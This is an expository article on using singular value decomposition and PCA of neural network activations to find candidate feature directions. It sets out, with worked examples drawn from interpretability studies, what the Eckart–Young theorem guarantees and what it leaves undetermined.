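# Singular value decomposition of neural network activations as a way to find feature directions: what the Eckart–Young theorem guarantees and what it does not

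## What is being decomposed, and what would count as a feature direction?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Training sets the network's weights, and the weights and the input together determine the activations, so nobody decides in advance what the activations mean. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, try to work out which properties of the input the activations encode.

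Singular value decomposition (SVD), a way of factoring any matrix into directions and sizes, is one of the older tools for finding feature directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case from 1991, when Jeffrey Elman applied a close relative of SVD, principal component analysis (PCA), to the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. SVD takes little compute and no training. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the k largest components of a matrix also give its closest possible approximation of rank k. The theorem is only about the matrix, so it takes extra assumptions to conclude that a model represents something like sentiment along one of these directions.

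### Activations as rows of a matrix

Most current work of this kind concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector of d numbers, its embedding. Every layer then computes two updates to that vector. The attention module brings in information from other tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token's vector on its own. The model adds both updates to what was already there. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector at a given token after ℓ layers is

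h_ℓ = h_0 + (attn_1 + mlp_1) + (attn_2 + mlp_2) + … + (attn_ℓ + mlp_ℓ).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. The stream's width d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

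If you rotate a model's residual stream, and rotate every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. So there is no particular reason to expect any single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything, and anyone who wants meaningful directions has to search for them. In the hidden layer of an MLP, however, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, say that such a layer has a privileged basis, which makes single coordinates, or neurons, at least plausible places to look for meaning.

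SVD decomposes an activation matrix A with n rows and d columns. Each row is the activation vector recorded at one layer for one of n tokens as the model runs on a lot of text. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) built one such matrix for each layer of three language models by sampling a million token positions at random from a standard text collection. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so its matrix for each layer is 1,000,000 by 768. Liu and Han ran the models on whole passages before sampling, so each row reflects the text before its token.

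Rows can represent things other than text tokens, such as squares on a game board. In *Decomposing Activations into Features*, Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023) describe a matrix that McGrath and colleagues made from the game-playing network AlphaZero. It had 640,000 rows of 256 numbers each, with one row for each of the 64 board squares in each of 10,000 game positions. By contrast, *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) uses the tokens of a single long prompt as the rows.

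### The linear representation hypothesis

Looking for directions only makes sense if the model stores information along directions. Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. It says that the activation on an input x is approximately a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

a(x) ≈ c_1(x) f_1 + c_2(x) f_2 + c_3(x) f_3 + …,

where each f_j is a unit vector belonging to one feature and c_j(x) is the strength of that feature on this input. The strengths themselves can be complicated, highly nonlinear functions of the input. Only the last step, from strengths to activation vector, has to be linear.

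Elhage and colleagues (2022) argue that this is the natural format for a network to use. A typical layer starts with a linear map, so a neuron can pick out a linearly stored property in one step, while a property stored in some other way would take several. More direct evidence goes back to the finding that word embeddings support arithmetic. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". But this evidence is less consistent than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, scored 75% on one test of such analogies and less than 30% on a larger one.

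The strong form of the hypothesis is that every feature has a direction. This looks false, since some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is that some features have directions. Lee and colleagues complain that this is close to unfalsifiable, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the features the claim covers. They want each claim to name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset.

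Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello, then tried to recover the state of the board with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input. Probes that distinguished "black piece" from "white piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes that distinguished "my piece" from "your piece" reached 99%. The model represented the board linearly, but in terms the researchers hadn't first thought of. This is a decent argument for methods like SVD, which need no list of properties in advance, but the person who later labels the directions can pick the wrong terms just as easily.

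The hypothesis also doesn't limit the number of features. A model may represent more features than the d dimensions of its activation space (superposition), but SVD returns at most d directions.

### Three things people mean by "feature"

The word "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues weigh up several and lean, without much attachment, towards a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Barez and colleagues require a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. When people decompose activations, they tend to use the word for at least three different claims about a direction:

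- it reconstructs the data, so that projecting the activations onto it and a few others loses little;
- a person can interpret it, meaning that the inputs with the largest projections have something recognisable in common;
- the model uses it, so that changing the activation along it changes the later computation in the corresponding way.

A direction can satisfy one of these and fail the others. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a toy example in which a layer of ten neurons computes x² from a single number x. Each neuron outputs zero up to some threshold and a linear function of x beyond it, and the output weights combine the ten results into a close approximation of x². Only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space matters, the one defined by the output weights. But the activations also vary along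 other directions, because the neurons have different thresholds and so their activations trace a bent curve as x changes. PCA on these activations would return several directions that reconstruct the curve well, and probably none of them would be the one that matters, because the output weights determine that direction and the activations contain no information about it.

Whether a human can interpret a direction doesn't determine whether it is a feature. The essay extends the example to a layer that computes 80,000 such functions at once with 40,000 neurons. Each function occupies a small subspace, and most directions in that subspace are by-products. These directions still respond mainly to inputs that involve their own function, so someone who looks at the inputs that activate one most strongly would see a sensible pattern, even if no later layer uses that direction. A model could also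 use a property for which humans have no word. Elhage and colleagues imagine a network for predicting protein structure that has learned a chemical regularity chemists haven't yet discovered.

These cases are constructed, so we can't tell from them how often real models look like this. They do establish that we can't distinguish "features of the activations" from "features of the model", in the essay's terms, using activations alone. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish forming a representation from using it. A successful probe is evidence that a property is present in the activations in linear form, but evidence that the model uses it has to come from an intervention.

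From here on, "feature" means a property of the input that the model represents and uses in its computation. A feature direction is the unit vector along which the feature's strength is supposed to vary. Directions that merely reconstruct the activations well or look meaningful are candidate feature directions.

### What the three factors mean

SVD writes the activation matrix as a product, A = UΣVᵀ.

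The rows of Vᵀ are the right singular vectors v_1, v_2, and so on. They are unit vectors in activation space, all at right angles to one another, and they are the candidate feature directions. Σ is a diagonal matrix holding the singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … ≥ 0, one per direction. U has one row per token, and the product UΣ holds the tokens' coordinates: its entry in row i and column j is a_i · v_j, the projection of the i-th activation onto the j-th direction. The singular value is the overall size of that column,

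σ_j² = (a_1 · v_j)² + (a_2 · v_j)² + … + (a_n · v_j)².

Each activation is a sum of fixed directions multiplied by token-specific strengths, a_i = (a_i · v_1) v_1 + (a_i · v_2) v_2 + …, the same form as in the linear representation hypothesis. People read singular vectors as features because of this shared form. But the form alone doesn't show that they are features, because many other sets of directions would also let you write every activation as such a sum. SVD picks the orthogonal set that captures as much of the total squared length as possible with the first direction, then as much of the remainder as possible with the next, and so on.

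Suppose four tokens have activations in two coordinates, giving a matrix with rows (2, 2), (2, 2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). SVD gives v_1 = (1, 1)/√2 with σ_1 = 4, and v_2 = (1, −1)/√2 with σ_2 = 2. The first two tokens have coordinates (2.83, 0) on these directions, and the last two have (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41). Keeping only v_1 recovers the first two tokens exactly and reconstructs the last two as zero, for a total squared error of 4. No other single direction does better, and keeping only the first original coordinate would give an error of 10. Now suppose the next layer uses the two original coordinates as separate features, say past tense and negation. Then v_1 is still the best one-direction summary of the data, but it points halfway between the two features because they happened to be large together in this sample.

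Flipping the signs of v_j and the matching column of U leaves the product unchanged, so the sign of each direction is arbitrary. The components are also nested, meaning the first five stay the same if you compute ten. Hänni and colleagues count this as an advantage over non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows no negative entries and often gives more readable directions, but those directions can change with the number requested.

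The SVD is often applied to weight matrices as well as to activations, but the results describe different things. A weight matrix W maps an input vector to an output vector. One set of its singular vectors gives input directions, the other gives the corresponding output directions, and each singular value is the factor by which W stretches an input direction when mapping it to its output direction. Computing this decomposition requires no activation data. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) decomposes the attention heads of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and *Beyond Components* (2025) does the same for attention and MLP weights in language models. The SVD of weights describes what a layer would do to any input vector, while the SVD of activations describes the vectors that actually occurred. The two can disagree completely, because a layer may strongly amplify a direction that rarely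 occurs in the data, or shrink the direction along which the data vary most to nearly zero.

### From matrix to labelled axis

You usually choose the inputs and the layer, subtract the average activation if you want PCA, decompose the activation matrix, and keep the first k singular vectors. Then you look at the inputs at both ends of each axis, label the axis, and test the label by intervening on the model.

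*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used all of these steps to study how language models represent the characters they play. The researchers wrote 275 roles, such as consultant and leviathan, and had three models answer 240 questions under five different instructions for each role, giving 1,200 answers per role. A separate language model judged whether each answer played the role, and the researchers dropped those that didn't. They averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over the tokens of the remaining answers, so each row of their matrix represents a character. The matrices had between 377 and 463 rows, more than the number of roles, because a role that a model played only partly got a separate row.

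The choice of rows largely determines which directions SVD can find. The components the team found accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in ordinary chat responses. The rest presumably reflected content and syntax, which the averaging had mostly removed from the rows. The site also matters. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that only 74.7% of the singular values of attention outputs exceed 1% of the largest, compared with all of them for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

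Studies differ in how they prepare the activations. Lu and colleagues subtracted the mean role vector. Liu and Han, fitting a related method, scaled every row to length one because a few tokens with very large activations otherwise made the fit slow and unstable. There is no agreed rule for how many components to keep. In the role study, 4 to 19 components covered 70% of the variance among roles, depending on which of the three models was used. McGrath and colleagues, using NMF on AlphaZero, tried a range of values and settled on 36.

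Labelling the components requires human judgement. For Llama 3.3 70B, the roles at one end of the first component (PC1) were ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan and bard, and those at the other end were interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer and consultant. Lu and colleagues labelled this axis as running from role-playing to Assistant-like. The other two models had nearly the same axis, with correlations above 0.92 in how the roles were arranged along it. The labels for later components are less certain. The second component seemed to separate collective beings such as swarms and hives from individuals in two of the models, and informal from systematic characters in the third. The researchers put a question mark after every label for the third component.

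PC1 reconstructed the role data, and people could interpret it. To test whether the models also used it, the team tried steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model generates text. Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to take on other identities completely, and stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style. The main experiments used a difference-in-means vector, which is the average activation of the model as its default Assistant minus the average over the roles. In the middle layer, this vector's cosine similarity with PC1 was above 0.71 in all three models, and steering with PC1 worked about as well. The researchers still recommend the difference-in-means to anyone repeating the study, because the first component of another model is not guaranteed to be the same axis.

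## What does the Eckart–Young theorem guarantee, and why is it true?

The Eckart–Young theorem guarantees that no other single direction could reconstruct Lu and colleagues' centred data better than their first component. The same guarantee holds for any matrix, including one of random noise, so they still had to test whether people could interpret the component and whether the models used it.

### The statement

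The rank of a matrix is the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains all its rows. A rank-k approximation of an activation matrix A therefore replaces the activations of all tokens with vectors from the same k-dimensional subspace. The truncated SVD, A_k, is one such approximation. It keeps only the k largest singular values and their vectors, so each of its rows is the projection of an activation onto the span of v_1, …, v_k.

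To call A_k the best approximation, we need a way to measure the distance between matrices. The usual measure is the Frobenius norm, ‖M‖_F, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. ‖A − B‖_F² is then the squared reconstruction error summed over all tokens. Another measure is the spectral norm, ‖M‖_2, which is the greatest length of Mz over all unit vectors z. If M is the error A − B, then Mz lists every token's error along the direction z, so the spectral norm measures the error along the direction where it is largest.

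The theorem covers both. For every matrix B of rank at most k,

‖A − B‖_F² ≥ ‖A − A_k‖_F² = σ_{k+1}² + σ_{k+2}² + …

‖A − B‖_2 ≥ ‖A − A_k‖_2 = σ_{k+1}.

You can therefore calculate the exact error from the singular values you drop. A later extension shows that A_k is also optimal in every unitarily invariant norm, a measure of a matrix's size that stays the same when you rotate its rows or columns. These norms depend only on the singular values. *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* (2015) gives the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, as another example.

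*On the Early History of the Singular Value Decomposition* (Stewart, 1993) credits the theorem to Erhard Schmidt, who proved it for integral equations in 1907, and calls the usual name incorrect. Hermann Weyl found a more elegant proof in 1912. Eckart and Young rediscovered the result in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank* (1936) while working on psychological testing. They had a table of many people's scores on a set of tests, and psychologists assumed that a few underlying factors could account for most of it. Such a table resembles an activation matrix, with people in place of tokens and tests in place of coordinates. Leon Mirsky extended the theorem to all unitarily invariant norms in 1960.

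### Why it holds for total squared error

If a matrix B has rank k, its rows b_i all lie in a k-dimensional subspace S. The squared error is a sum over tokens, ‖a_1 − b_1‖² + ‖a_2 − b_2‖² + …, and the point of S closest to a_i is its orthogonal projection onto S, Pa_i. Replacing each b_i with Pa_i therefore never increases the error, as the online textbook chapter *More advanced material* shows row by row. This leaves only S to choose.

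An activation, its projection and the error between them form a right-angled triangle, so ‖a_i − Pa_i‖² = ‖a_i‖² − ‖Pa_i‖². Adding this up over all tokens gives

squared error = ‖A‖_F² − E(S), where E(S) = ‖Pa_1‖² + ‖Pa_2‖² + … + ‖Pa_n‖².

E(S) is the energy that the subspace S captures. Since ‖A‖_F² doesn't depend on S, the subspace that captures the most energy has the smallest error.

To find it, pick k orthonormal vectors w_1, …, w_k that span S. The captured energy is then ‖Aw_1‖² + … + ‖Aw_k‖². The SVD of A turns each of these terms into a sum over singular values, ‖Aw‖² = σ_1²(v_1 · w)² + … + σ_d²(v_d · w)². Collecting the terms that belong to each singular value gives

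E(S) = p_1σ_1² + p_2σ_2² + … + p_dσ_d², where p_j = (v_j · w_1)² + … + (v_j · w_k)².

The weight p_j is the squared length of the projection of v_j onto S. Since v_j is a unit vector, p_j lies between 0 and 1. The weights also add up to k, because each of the k vectors w contributes its own squared length, which is 1. (If you count only the directions with nonzero singular values, the total is at most k.)

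So E(S) is a weighted sum of σ_1², σ_2², …, where each weight is between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to k. The sum is largest when the k largest values each get weight 1, so E(S) is at most σ_1² + … + σ_k². The subspace spanned by v_1, …, v_k reaches this maximum. Subtracting the maximum from ‖A‖_F², which is the sum of all the σ_j², leaves the sum of the discarded values, σ_{k+1}² + σ_{k+2}² + …. Schmidt's proof, which Stewart calls "certainly not pretty", relies on the same inequality.

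For example, suppose two tokens have activations (3, 1) and (1, 3). The singular values are 4 and 2, with v_1 = (1, 1)/√2 and v_2 = (1, −1)/√2. Projecting onto v_1 sends both tokens to (2, 2), so every entry of A_1 is 2. Each of the four entries is off by 1, so the squared error is 4, which is σ_2². If you kept only the first coordinate instead, you would lose the entries 1 and 3, for a squared error of 10. The error is larger because the first coordinate axis is at 45° to both v_1 and v_2, so the weights p_1 and p_2 are both ½ and the axis captures only 16/2 + 4/2 = 10 of the total energy of 20.

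A_1 captures 80% of the energy here, and yet it makes the two tokens identical. If a later layer treats them differently, it can only do so by using the part that A_1 discards. (Subtracting the mean activation first would have kept exactly that part.)

### Why it holds for the worst direction

The spectral case needs only a count of dimensions. If B has rank at most k, the vectors z with Bz = 0 form a subspace of dimension at least d − k. The vectors v_1, …, v_{k+1} span a subspace of dimension k + 1. These dimensions add up to at least d + 1, one more than the whole space has room for, so the two subspaces must share some unit vector z. Along this z, B reconstructs nothing, and the error is all of A:

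‖(A − B)z‖² = ‖Az‖² = σ_1²(v_1 · z)² + … + σ_{k+1}²(v_{k+1} · z)² ≥ σ_{k+1}².

The last step holds because the squares (v_j · z)² add up to 1 and every singular value in the sum is at least σ_{k+1}. The largest singular value of A − A_k is σ_{k+1}, so A_k attains the bound. Weyl's 1912 proof used this argument.

Li and Strang, in *An elementary proof of Mirsky's low rank approximation theorem*, push the same count further. They also require z to be at right angles to the first j − 1 right singular vectors of the error matrix A − B, and they look for it in the span of v_1, …, v_{k+j}. The dimensions again add up to at least d + 1, so such a z exists, and it follows that

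σ_j(A − B) ≥ σ_{k+j}(A) for every j.

The number on the right is the j-th singular value of A − A_k, so every singular value of the error is at least as large as the corresponding singular value of the SVD's error. Squaring and summing these inequalities gives the Frobenius case again in one line, as Shiozaki (2026) shows in *The Eckart–Young–Mirsky Theorem*.

For other unitarily invariant norms, the proof also uses the fact that lowering a singular value never raises the norm. Flipping the sign of one entry in a diagonal matrix leaves its singular values unchanged, and therefore its norm. Replacing that entry with a number smaller in absolute value gives a weighted average of the original and flipped matrices, so by the triangle inequality its norm can't be greater than theirs.

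The spectral bound also limits the error on any single token to σ_{k+1}, but in practice this limit is too loose to be useful because singular values grow with the number of rows. With a million tokens, σ_{k+1} is 1,000 times the root-mean-square projection onto v_{k+1}, so A_k can reconstruct a rare kind of token very badly and still be optimal overall.

### A unique reconstruction with no unique axes

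*A Generalization of the Eckart-Young-Mirsky Matrix Approximation Theorem* (Golub, Hoffman and Stewart, 1987) states that if A has rank greater than k, A_k is the only best rank-k approximation in the Frobenius norm if and only if σ_k > σ_{k+1}. Moving weight from the top k singular directions to the others then captures less energy, whereas if σ_k = σ_{k+1}, you can swap one tied direction for another without changing the error. Near-ties barely affect the minimum error, and *Low-Rank Matrix Approximations Do Not Need a Singular Value Gap* (2018) derives error bounds that don't depend on a gap. But when the values are nearly tied, small changes in A can still change the directions a lot.

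Even a clear gap between singular values doesn't make the best approximation unique in the spectral norm. In the two-token example, any matrix whose entries all equal the same number between 1 and 3, such as 1.5, has a spectral error of 2, the same as A_1.

Even when A_k is unique, there are infinitely many ways to write it as directions and strengths. Let V_k be the matrix with columns v_1, …, v_k, and let C hold the tokens' coordinates on those directions. Then for any invertible k-by-k matrix Q,

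A_k = C V_kᵀ = (C Q⁻¹)(Q V_kᵀ).

The rows of Q V_kᵀ are a different set of k directions, with coordinates C Q⁻¹, and they give exactly the same reconstruction. Even if the directions must be orthonormal, Q can still be any rotation, which has 1,225 free angles when k = 50. In the two-token example with k = 2, v_1 and v_2 reconstruct the data perfectly, and so do the two original coordinate axes. A low error is therefore evidence for a subspace, but not for any particular set of axes within it.

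SVD finds its directions greedily, one at a time, so they are determined up to sign as long as the singular values all differ.

This greedy procedure also finds the best k-dimensional subspace. Any k-dimensional subspace contains a unit vector at right angles to v_1, …, v_{k−1}, and that vector captures at most σ_k². By the same reasoning for smaller k, the subspace's other k − 1 dimensions capture at most σ_1² + … + σ_{k−1}². Plaut (2018) adds in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* that for centred data the resulting coordinates are uncorrelated.

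The singular vectors have a sound definition, but it depends on the analyst requiring directions that are orthogonal and ordered by energy. There is no obvious reason why a network's features would meet these requirements.

Eckart and Young raised a version of this problem in their original paper. They asked whether the components of a score table could be the independent factors behind people's performance, and suggested giving the same tests to two groups of people and decomposing each group's scores separately. If the test directions agreed within reasonable error, they considered the interpretation appropriate. For activations, that would mean comparing the right singular vectors from two different collections of text. This check would reveal axes that are accidents of one sample, but not an axis that blends two features which tend to occur together in all ordinary text, because the same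 blend would appear in both collections.

### Linear autoencoders find the same subspace

Learning the directions by gradient descent doesn't remove the ambiguity. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. In a linear autoencoder, an encoder matrix W_1 turns each activation into k numbers, a decoder matrix W_2 turns those back into d numbers, and training minimises the squared error.

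Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, showed that when the eigenvalues are distinct and nonzero, the error has only one minimum, at which W_2W_1 is the projection onto the span of the top k eigenvectors. Every other point where the gradient vanishes is a saddle point, so training can't settle in a bad local minimum. But the minimum fixes only the product W_2W_1, so the separate matrices are determined only up to an invertible matrix, like Q above. Baldi and Hornik expected that matrix to look rather random in practice. They thought this was why earlier simulations hadn't made the connection with PCA apparent, since the work seemed to be spread evenly over the hidden units.

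You can recover the axes by adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the objective, then taking an SVD of the trained decoder matrix. Plaut trained linear autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and found that this SVD gave approximately the principal components, although the decoder's own columns did not resemble them. His attempted proof was wrong, and he now states the result as a hypothesis. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, found the explanation in his code, which included this common penalty. They proved that the penalty rules out every choice of Q except rotations and reflections, which an SVD of the decoder can undo. The penalty also shrinks every component and removes those whose σ² is below its strength.

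If each hidden unit has a different penalty, even the last SVD is unnecessary. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) proves that the hidden units then line up with the ordered principal components at the optimum. *PCAE* (2026) points out that such schemes don't carry over to nonlinear autoencoders. In all these cases the penalty determines the axes, since the reconstruction error is the same for every choice of them.

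### What the theorem takes as given

The theorem makes no assumptions about where the data came from, but it takes several things as fixed, and changing any of them can change which directions are optimal.

- **The sample.** A_k is the best approximation of this matrix, which depends on the text that someone chose to run through the model. For a new token, the error is simply its distance from the subspace, as Baldi and Hornik note, and nothing in the theorem limits that distance.
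- **Squared error.** A token whose activation is 1,000 times longer than usual contributes as much energy as a million ordinary tokens, so a handful of outliers can determine v_1.
- **Equal weights.** Eckart and Young state explicitly that every element of the matrix counts equally. If you multiply the second coordinate by ten in the two-token example, v_1 turns from 45° to within 4° of the second axis, even though the next layer could compensate exactly by dividing its weights on that coordinate by ten. Golub and colleagues recommend rescaling rows and columns when the errors in them have unequal variances, but if you give every entry its own arbitrary weight, there is in general no formula for the best approximation.
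- **One linear subspace for all inputs.** Suppose that each token's activation has length one and lies along just one of 768 perpendicular axes, with equally many tokens on each. A single direction and a single number describe any token perfectly. But the best rank-100 approximation captures only 100/768 of the energy, or 13%, because all the tokens have to share the same 100 directions. The singular values are also all equal, so SVD has no reason to return the original axes.

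The last example also shows that the best approximation can be poor. Whether a small k is enough depends on how quickly the singular values fall, which you can only learn by computing them.

### Computing it for millions of tokens

Eckart and Young warned that the numerical work might be prohibitive. Today the main difficulty is memory. A million activations from GPT-2 Small take about 3 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and a hundred million take about 300. Fortunately you don't have to store them, because the right singular vectors depend only on the d-by-d matrix

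AᵀA = a_1a_1ᵀ + a_2a_2ᵀ + … + a_na_nᵀ = VΣ²Vᵀ,

where each activation a_i is written as a column. You run the model on a batch of text, add the batch's contribution to the running total, and throw the activations away. At the end, you compute the eigenvectors of the total, which are v_1, v_2, …, and its eigenvalues, which are σ_1², σ_2², …. Dividing the total by n gives the second-moment matrix, which has the same eigenvectors. For GPT-2 Small it has only about 590,000 entries, however many tokens you use. If you also want the tokens' coordinates, you run the text through the model again and project each activation onto the directions you found.

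This shortcut reduces numerical precision. The eigenvalues of AᵀA are the squares of A's singular values, so a direction whose singular value is a ten-thousandth of the largest has an eigenvalue that is a hundred-millionth of the largest, and single-precision arithmetic loses it in rounding error. This rarely matters for the top components, but it does for anyone studying the small ones. Plaut notes that people often prefer to apply SVD directly when the data fit in memory.

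When d is very large and you need only a few components, randomised SVD takes less compute. You multiply A by a random matrix with slightly more than k columns. Each column of the result is a random mixture of the columns of A, and the directions with large singular values dominate these mixtures. You then find an orthonormal basis for the mixtures, project A onto it, and compute an ordinary SVD of the much smaller matrix that results. Multiplying the mixtures by Aᵀ and then A a few times before finding the basis makes the answer more accurate.

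How accurate an approximate SVD needs to be depends on its use. *Randomized Block Krylov Methods for Stronger and Faster Approximate Singular Value Decomposition* (2015) includes a proof that if the squared Frobenius error is within some amount η of the minimum, then the squared spectral error is also within η of its minimum. This guarantee is weaker than it looks when there are many small singular values. Suppose the exact method would discard 700 directions with σ² = 1 each, for a squared Frobenius error of 700. An approximate method that misses a direction with σ² = 8 and keeps one of the small ones instead has an error of 707, only 1% above the minimum. That hardly matters for compressing the data, but someone looking for features may have wanted the missing direction, so the exact calculation is safer whenever a d-by-d matrix fits in memory.

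## How does PCA differ from plain SVD, and does subtracting the mean matter?

PCA is an SVD of the activation matrix after you subtract the average activation from every row. This step is easy to skip by accident. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, point out that the covariance function in R subtracts the mean automatically, while an SVD routine decomposes whatever matrix you give it. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, note that some fields use the name SVD only for the uncentred version. Subtracting the mean matters for language models because the average activation vector is often so long that it determines the first singular vector.

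### Where the mean goes

Let μ be the mean activation and write each activation as a_i = μ + c_i, where c_i is the token's deviation from the mean. The deviations sum to zero, so when you multiply out the second-moment matrix M, the terms that contain μ and c_i once each cancel:

M = AᵀA/n = (1/n) [(μ + c_1)(μ + c_1)ᵀ + … + (μ + c_n)(μ + c_n)ᵀ] = S + μμᵀ.

Here S is the covariance matrix, the average of c_ic_iᵀ. The right singular vectors of A are the eigenvectors of M, and the principal components are the eigenvectors of S. Since M = S + μμᵀ, M has an extra ‖μ‖² of energy along the mean and none in directions orthogonal to it.

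The identity also makes centring cheap when there are too many activations to store. Alongside the running total for AᵀA, you keep a running sum of the activations, and you subtract μμᵀ at the end. (If the mean is much longer than the deviations, this subtracts two nearly equal numbers and loses precision. Subtracting a rough estimate of the mean from each activation beforehand avoids the problem.)

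Geometrically, plain SVD finds the best k-dimensional subspace through the origin, while PCA finds the best k-dimensional flat surface anywhere in the space. To see why that surface passes through the mean, take any surface through a point b, and let P be the projection onto its directions. The average squared error is

(1/n) [‖(I − P)c_1‖² + … + ‖(I − P)c_n‖²] + ‖(I − P)(μ − b)‖².

Only the last term depends on b, and choosing b = μ makes it zero. The rest is the reconstruction error of the centred matrix, to which the Eckart–Young theorem applies.

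### Which one reconstructs better?

With the same number of components, PCA never does worse. If plain SVD gets one more component, it never does worse than PCA:

error of SVD with k + 1 components ≤ error of PCA with k components ≤ error of SVD with k components.

The first inequality holds because every PCA reconstruction is μ plus a combination of k directions. All the reconstructions therefore lie in the span of k + 1 vectors, and plain SVD finds the best subspace of dimension k + 1. The second holds because a subspace through the origin is one of the flat surfaces PCA searches over.

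Honeine (2014) proves a stronger result in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning*. If m_1 ≥ m_2 ≥ … are the eigenvalues of M and s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ … are those of S, then m_{j+1} ≤ s_j ≤ m_j for every j. Summing these inequalities over the discarded components gives the ordering of the errors.

So PCA has an advantage at equal k because it also stores the mean, which acts as an extra component with a fixed strength of 1 for every token. For GPT-2 Small, PCA with ten components and plain SVD with eleven both store eleven vectors of 768 numbers, but plain SVD also needs an eleventh coordinate for each token. When someone reports that centring improved reconstruction at the same k, it is worth checking whether they counted the mean as a component.

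For example, take four tokens with activations (2, 4), (2, 2), (−2, 4) and (−2, 2). Their mean is μ = (0, 3) and their covariance matrix is S = diag(4, 1). Adding μμᵀ gives M = diag(4, 10). Plain SVD's top direction is therefore the second axis, which is the direction of the mean, while PCA's is the first axis. The average squared error is 4 for plain SVD with one component, 1 for PCA with one component and 0 for plain SVD with two.

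The first singular vector, v_1, captures 10/14, or 71%, of the energy here but explains only 20% of the variance. The tokens' coordinates on it are 4, 2, 4 and 2, which mostly reflect the offset they all share. PC1 separates the first two tokens from the last two and explains 80% of the variance. Shares of energy and shares of variance aren't comparable, and a large share of energy for v_1 may just mean that the activations are far from the origin.

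### Is the first singular vector simply the mean?

Kim and You describe a "folk theorem" that v_1 points in almost the same direction as the mean when the mean is long. A related folk practice is to skip the centring, discard v_1 and use v_2 onwards as if they were the principal components.

Multiplying the mean by M gives Mμ = Sμ + ‖μ‖²μ, so μ is an eigenvector of M only if it is an eigenvector of S. For v_1 to point exactly along the mean, the mean must therefore lie along a principal component, and ‖μ‖² plus the variance along that component must exceed the variance along every other component. The four tokens satisfy both conditions, since 9 + 1 is greater than 4. If their mean were moved to (0, 1), M would be diag(4, 2), and v_1 would be perpendicular to the mean.

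Kim and You prove that if the mean lies along PC1, the two decompositions have the same right singular vectors. Only the first singular value and its left singular vector differ.

In general, the mean doesn't lie along any principal component, and v_1 is a compromise between the mean and the directions of high variance. With S = diag(4, 1) as before and μ = (1, 2), M has 5 in both diagonal entries and 2 in the others, and its first eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2. This vector has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the mean, but it is neither parallel to the mean nor a principal component. The second singular vector, (1, −1)/√2, isn't a principal component either, so discarding v_1 would leave an equal mix of the two principal components.

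An exact formula explains the compromise. Jorge Cadima and Ian Jolliffe derived it in *On Relationships Between Uncentred and Column-Centred Principal Component Analysis* (2009), and Honeine later gave a shorter proof. Let w_j be the direction of the j-th principal component. If you evaluate v_iᵀMw_j once with v_i as an eigenvector of M and once with M = S + μμᵀ, you get

(m_i − s_j)(v_i · w_j) = (v_i · μ)(w_j · μ).

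The coordinate of v_1 on each w_j is therefore proportional to (w_j · μ)/(m_1 − s_j). The numerator is the mean's coordinate on w_j. The denominator is smaller for high-variance components, so v_1 is the mean tilted towards the axes along which the data vary most. When m_1 is far larger than every s_j, the denominators are nearly equal and v_1 points almost exactly along the mean.

Two bounds limit the tilt. Rearranged in terms of the covariance matrix, Kim and You's condition is

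cos²(v_1, μ) ≥ 1 − (s_1 − s_d)/‖μ‖².

To guarantee a cosine of 0.99 between v_1 and the mean, the squared length of the mean has to be about 50 times the difference between the largest and smallest variances. A larger sample does not make this condition easier to meet, contrary to what Kim and You suggest, because the eigenvalues in their version also grow in proportion to n, and n cancels. Honeine's bound, cos²(v_1, μ) ≥ (m_1 − s_1)/‖μ‖², is never weaker. It means that v_1 must be close to the mean if centring lowers the top eigenvalue by nearly ‖μ‖². Honeine also shows that PC1 is always at least as close to v_1 as it is to the mean. In practice, you can compute the cosine directly.

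Mukherjee and Zhang (2022) state in *Compressibility* that if v_1 lies along the mean, the i-th principal component is the (i + 1)-th uncentred singular vector. This also requires the centred data to vary little along the mean. In the four-token example, PC1 is v_2, but PC2 is v_1. Mukherjee and Zhang found near-alignment in single-cell gene-expression data, where clustering worked about equally well with or without centring. Jolliffe and Cadima report that the two analyses are often more similar than you might expect, especially when the mean vector is long.

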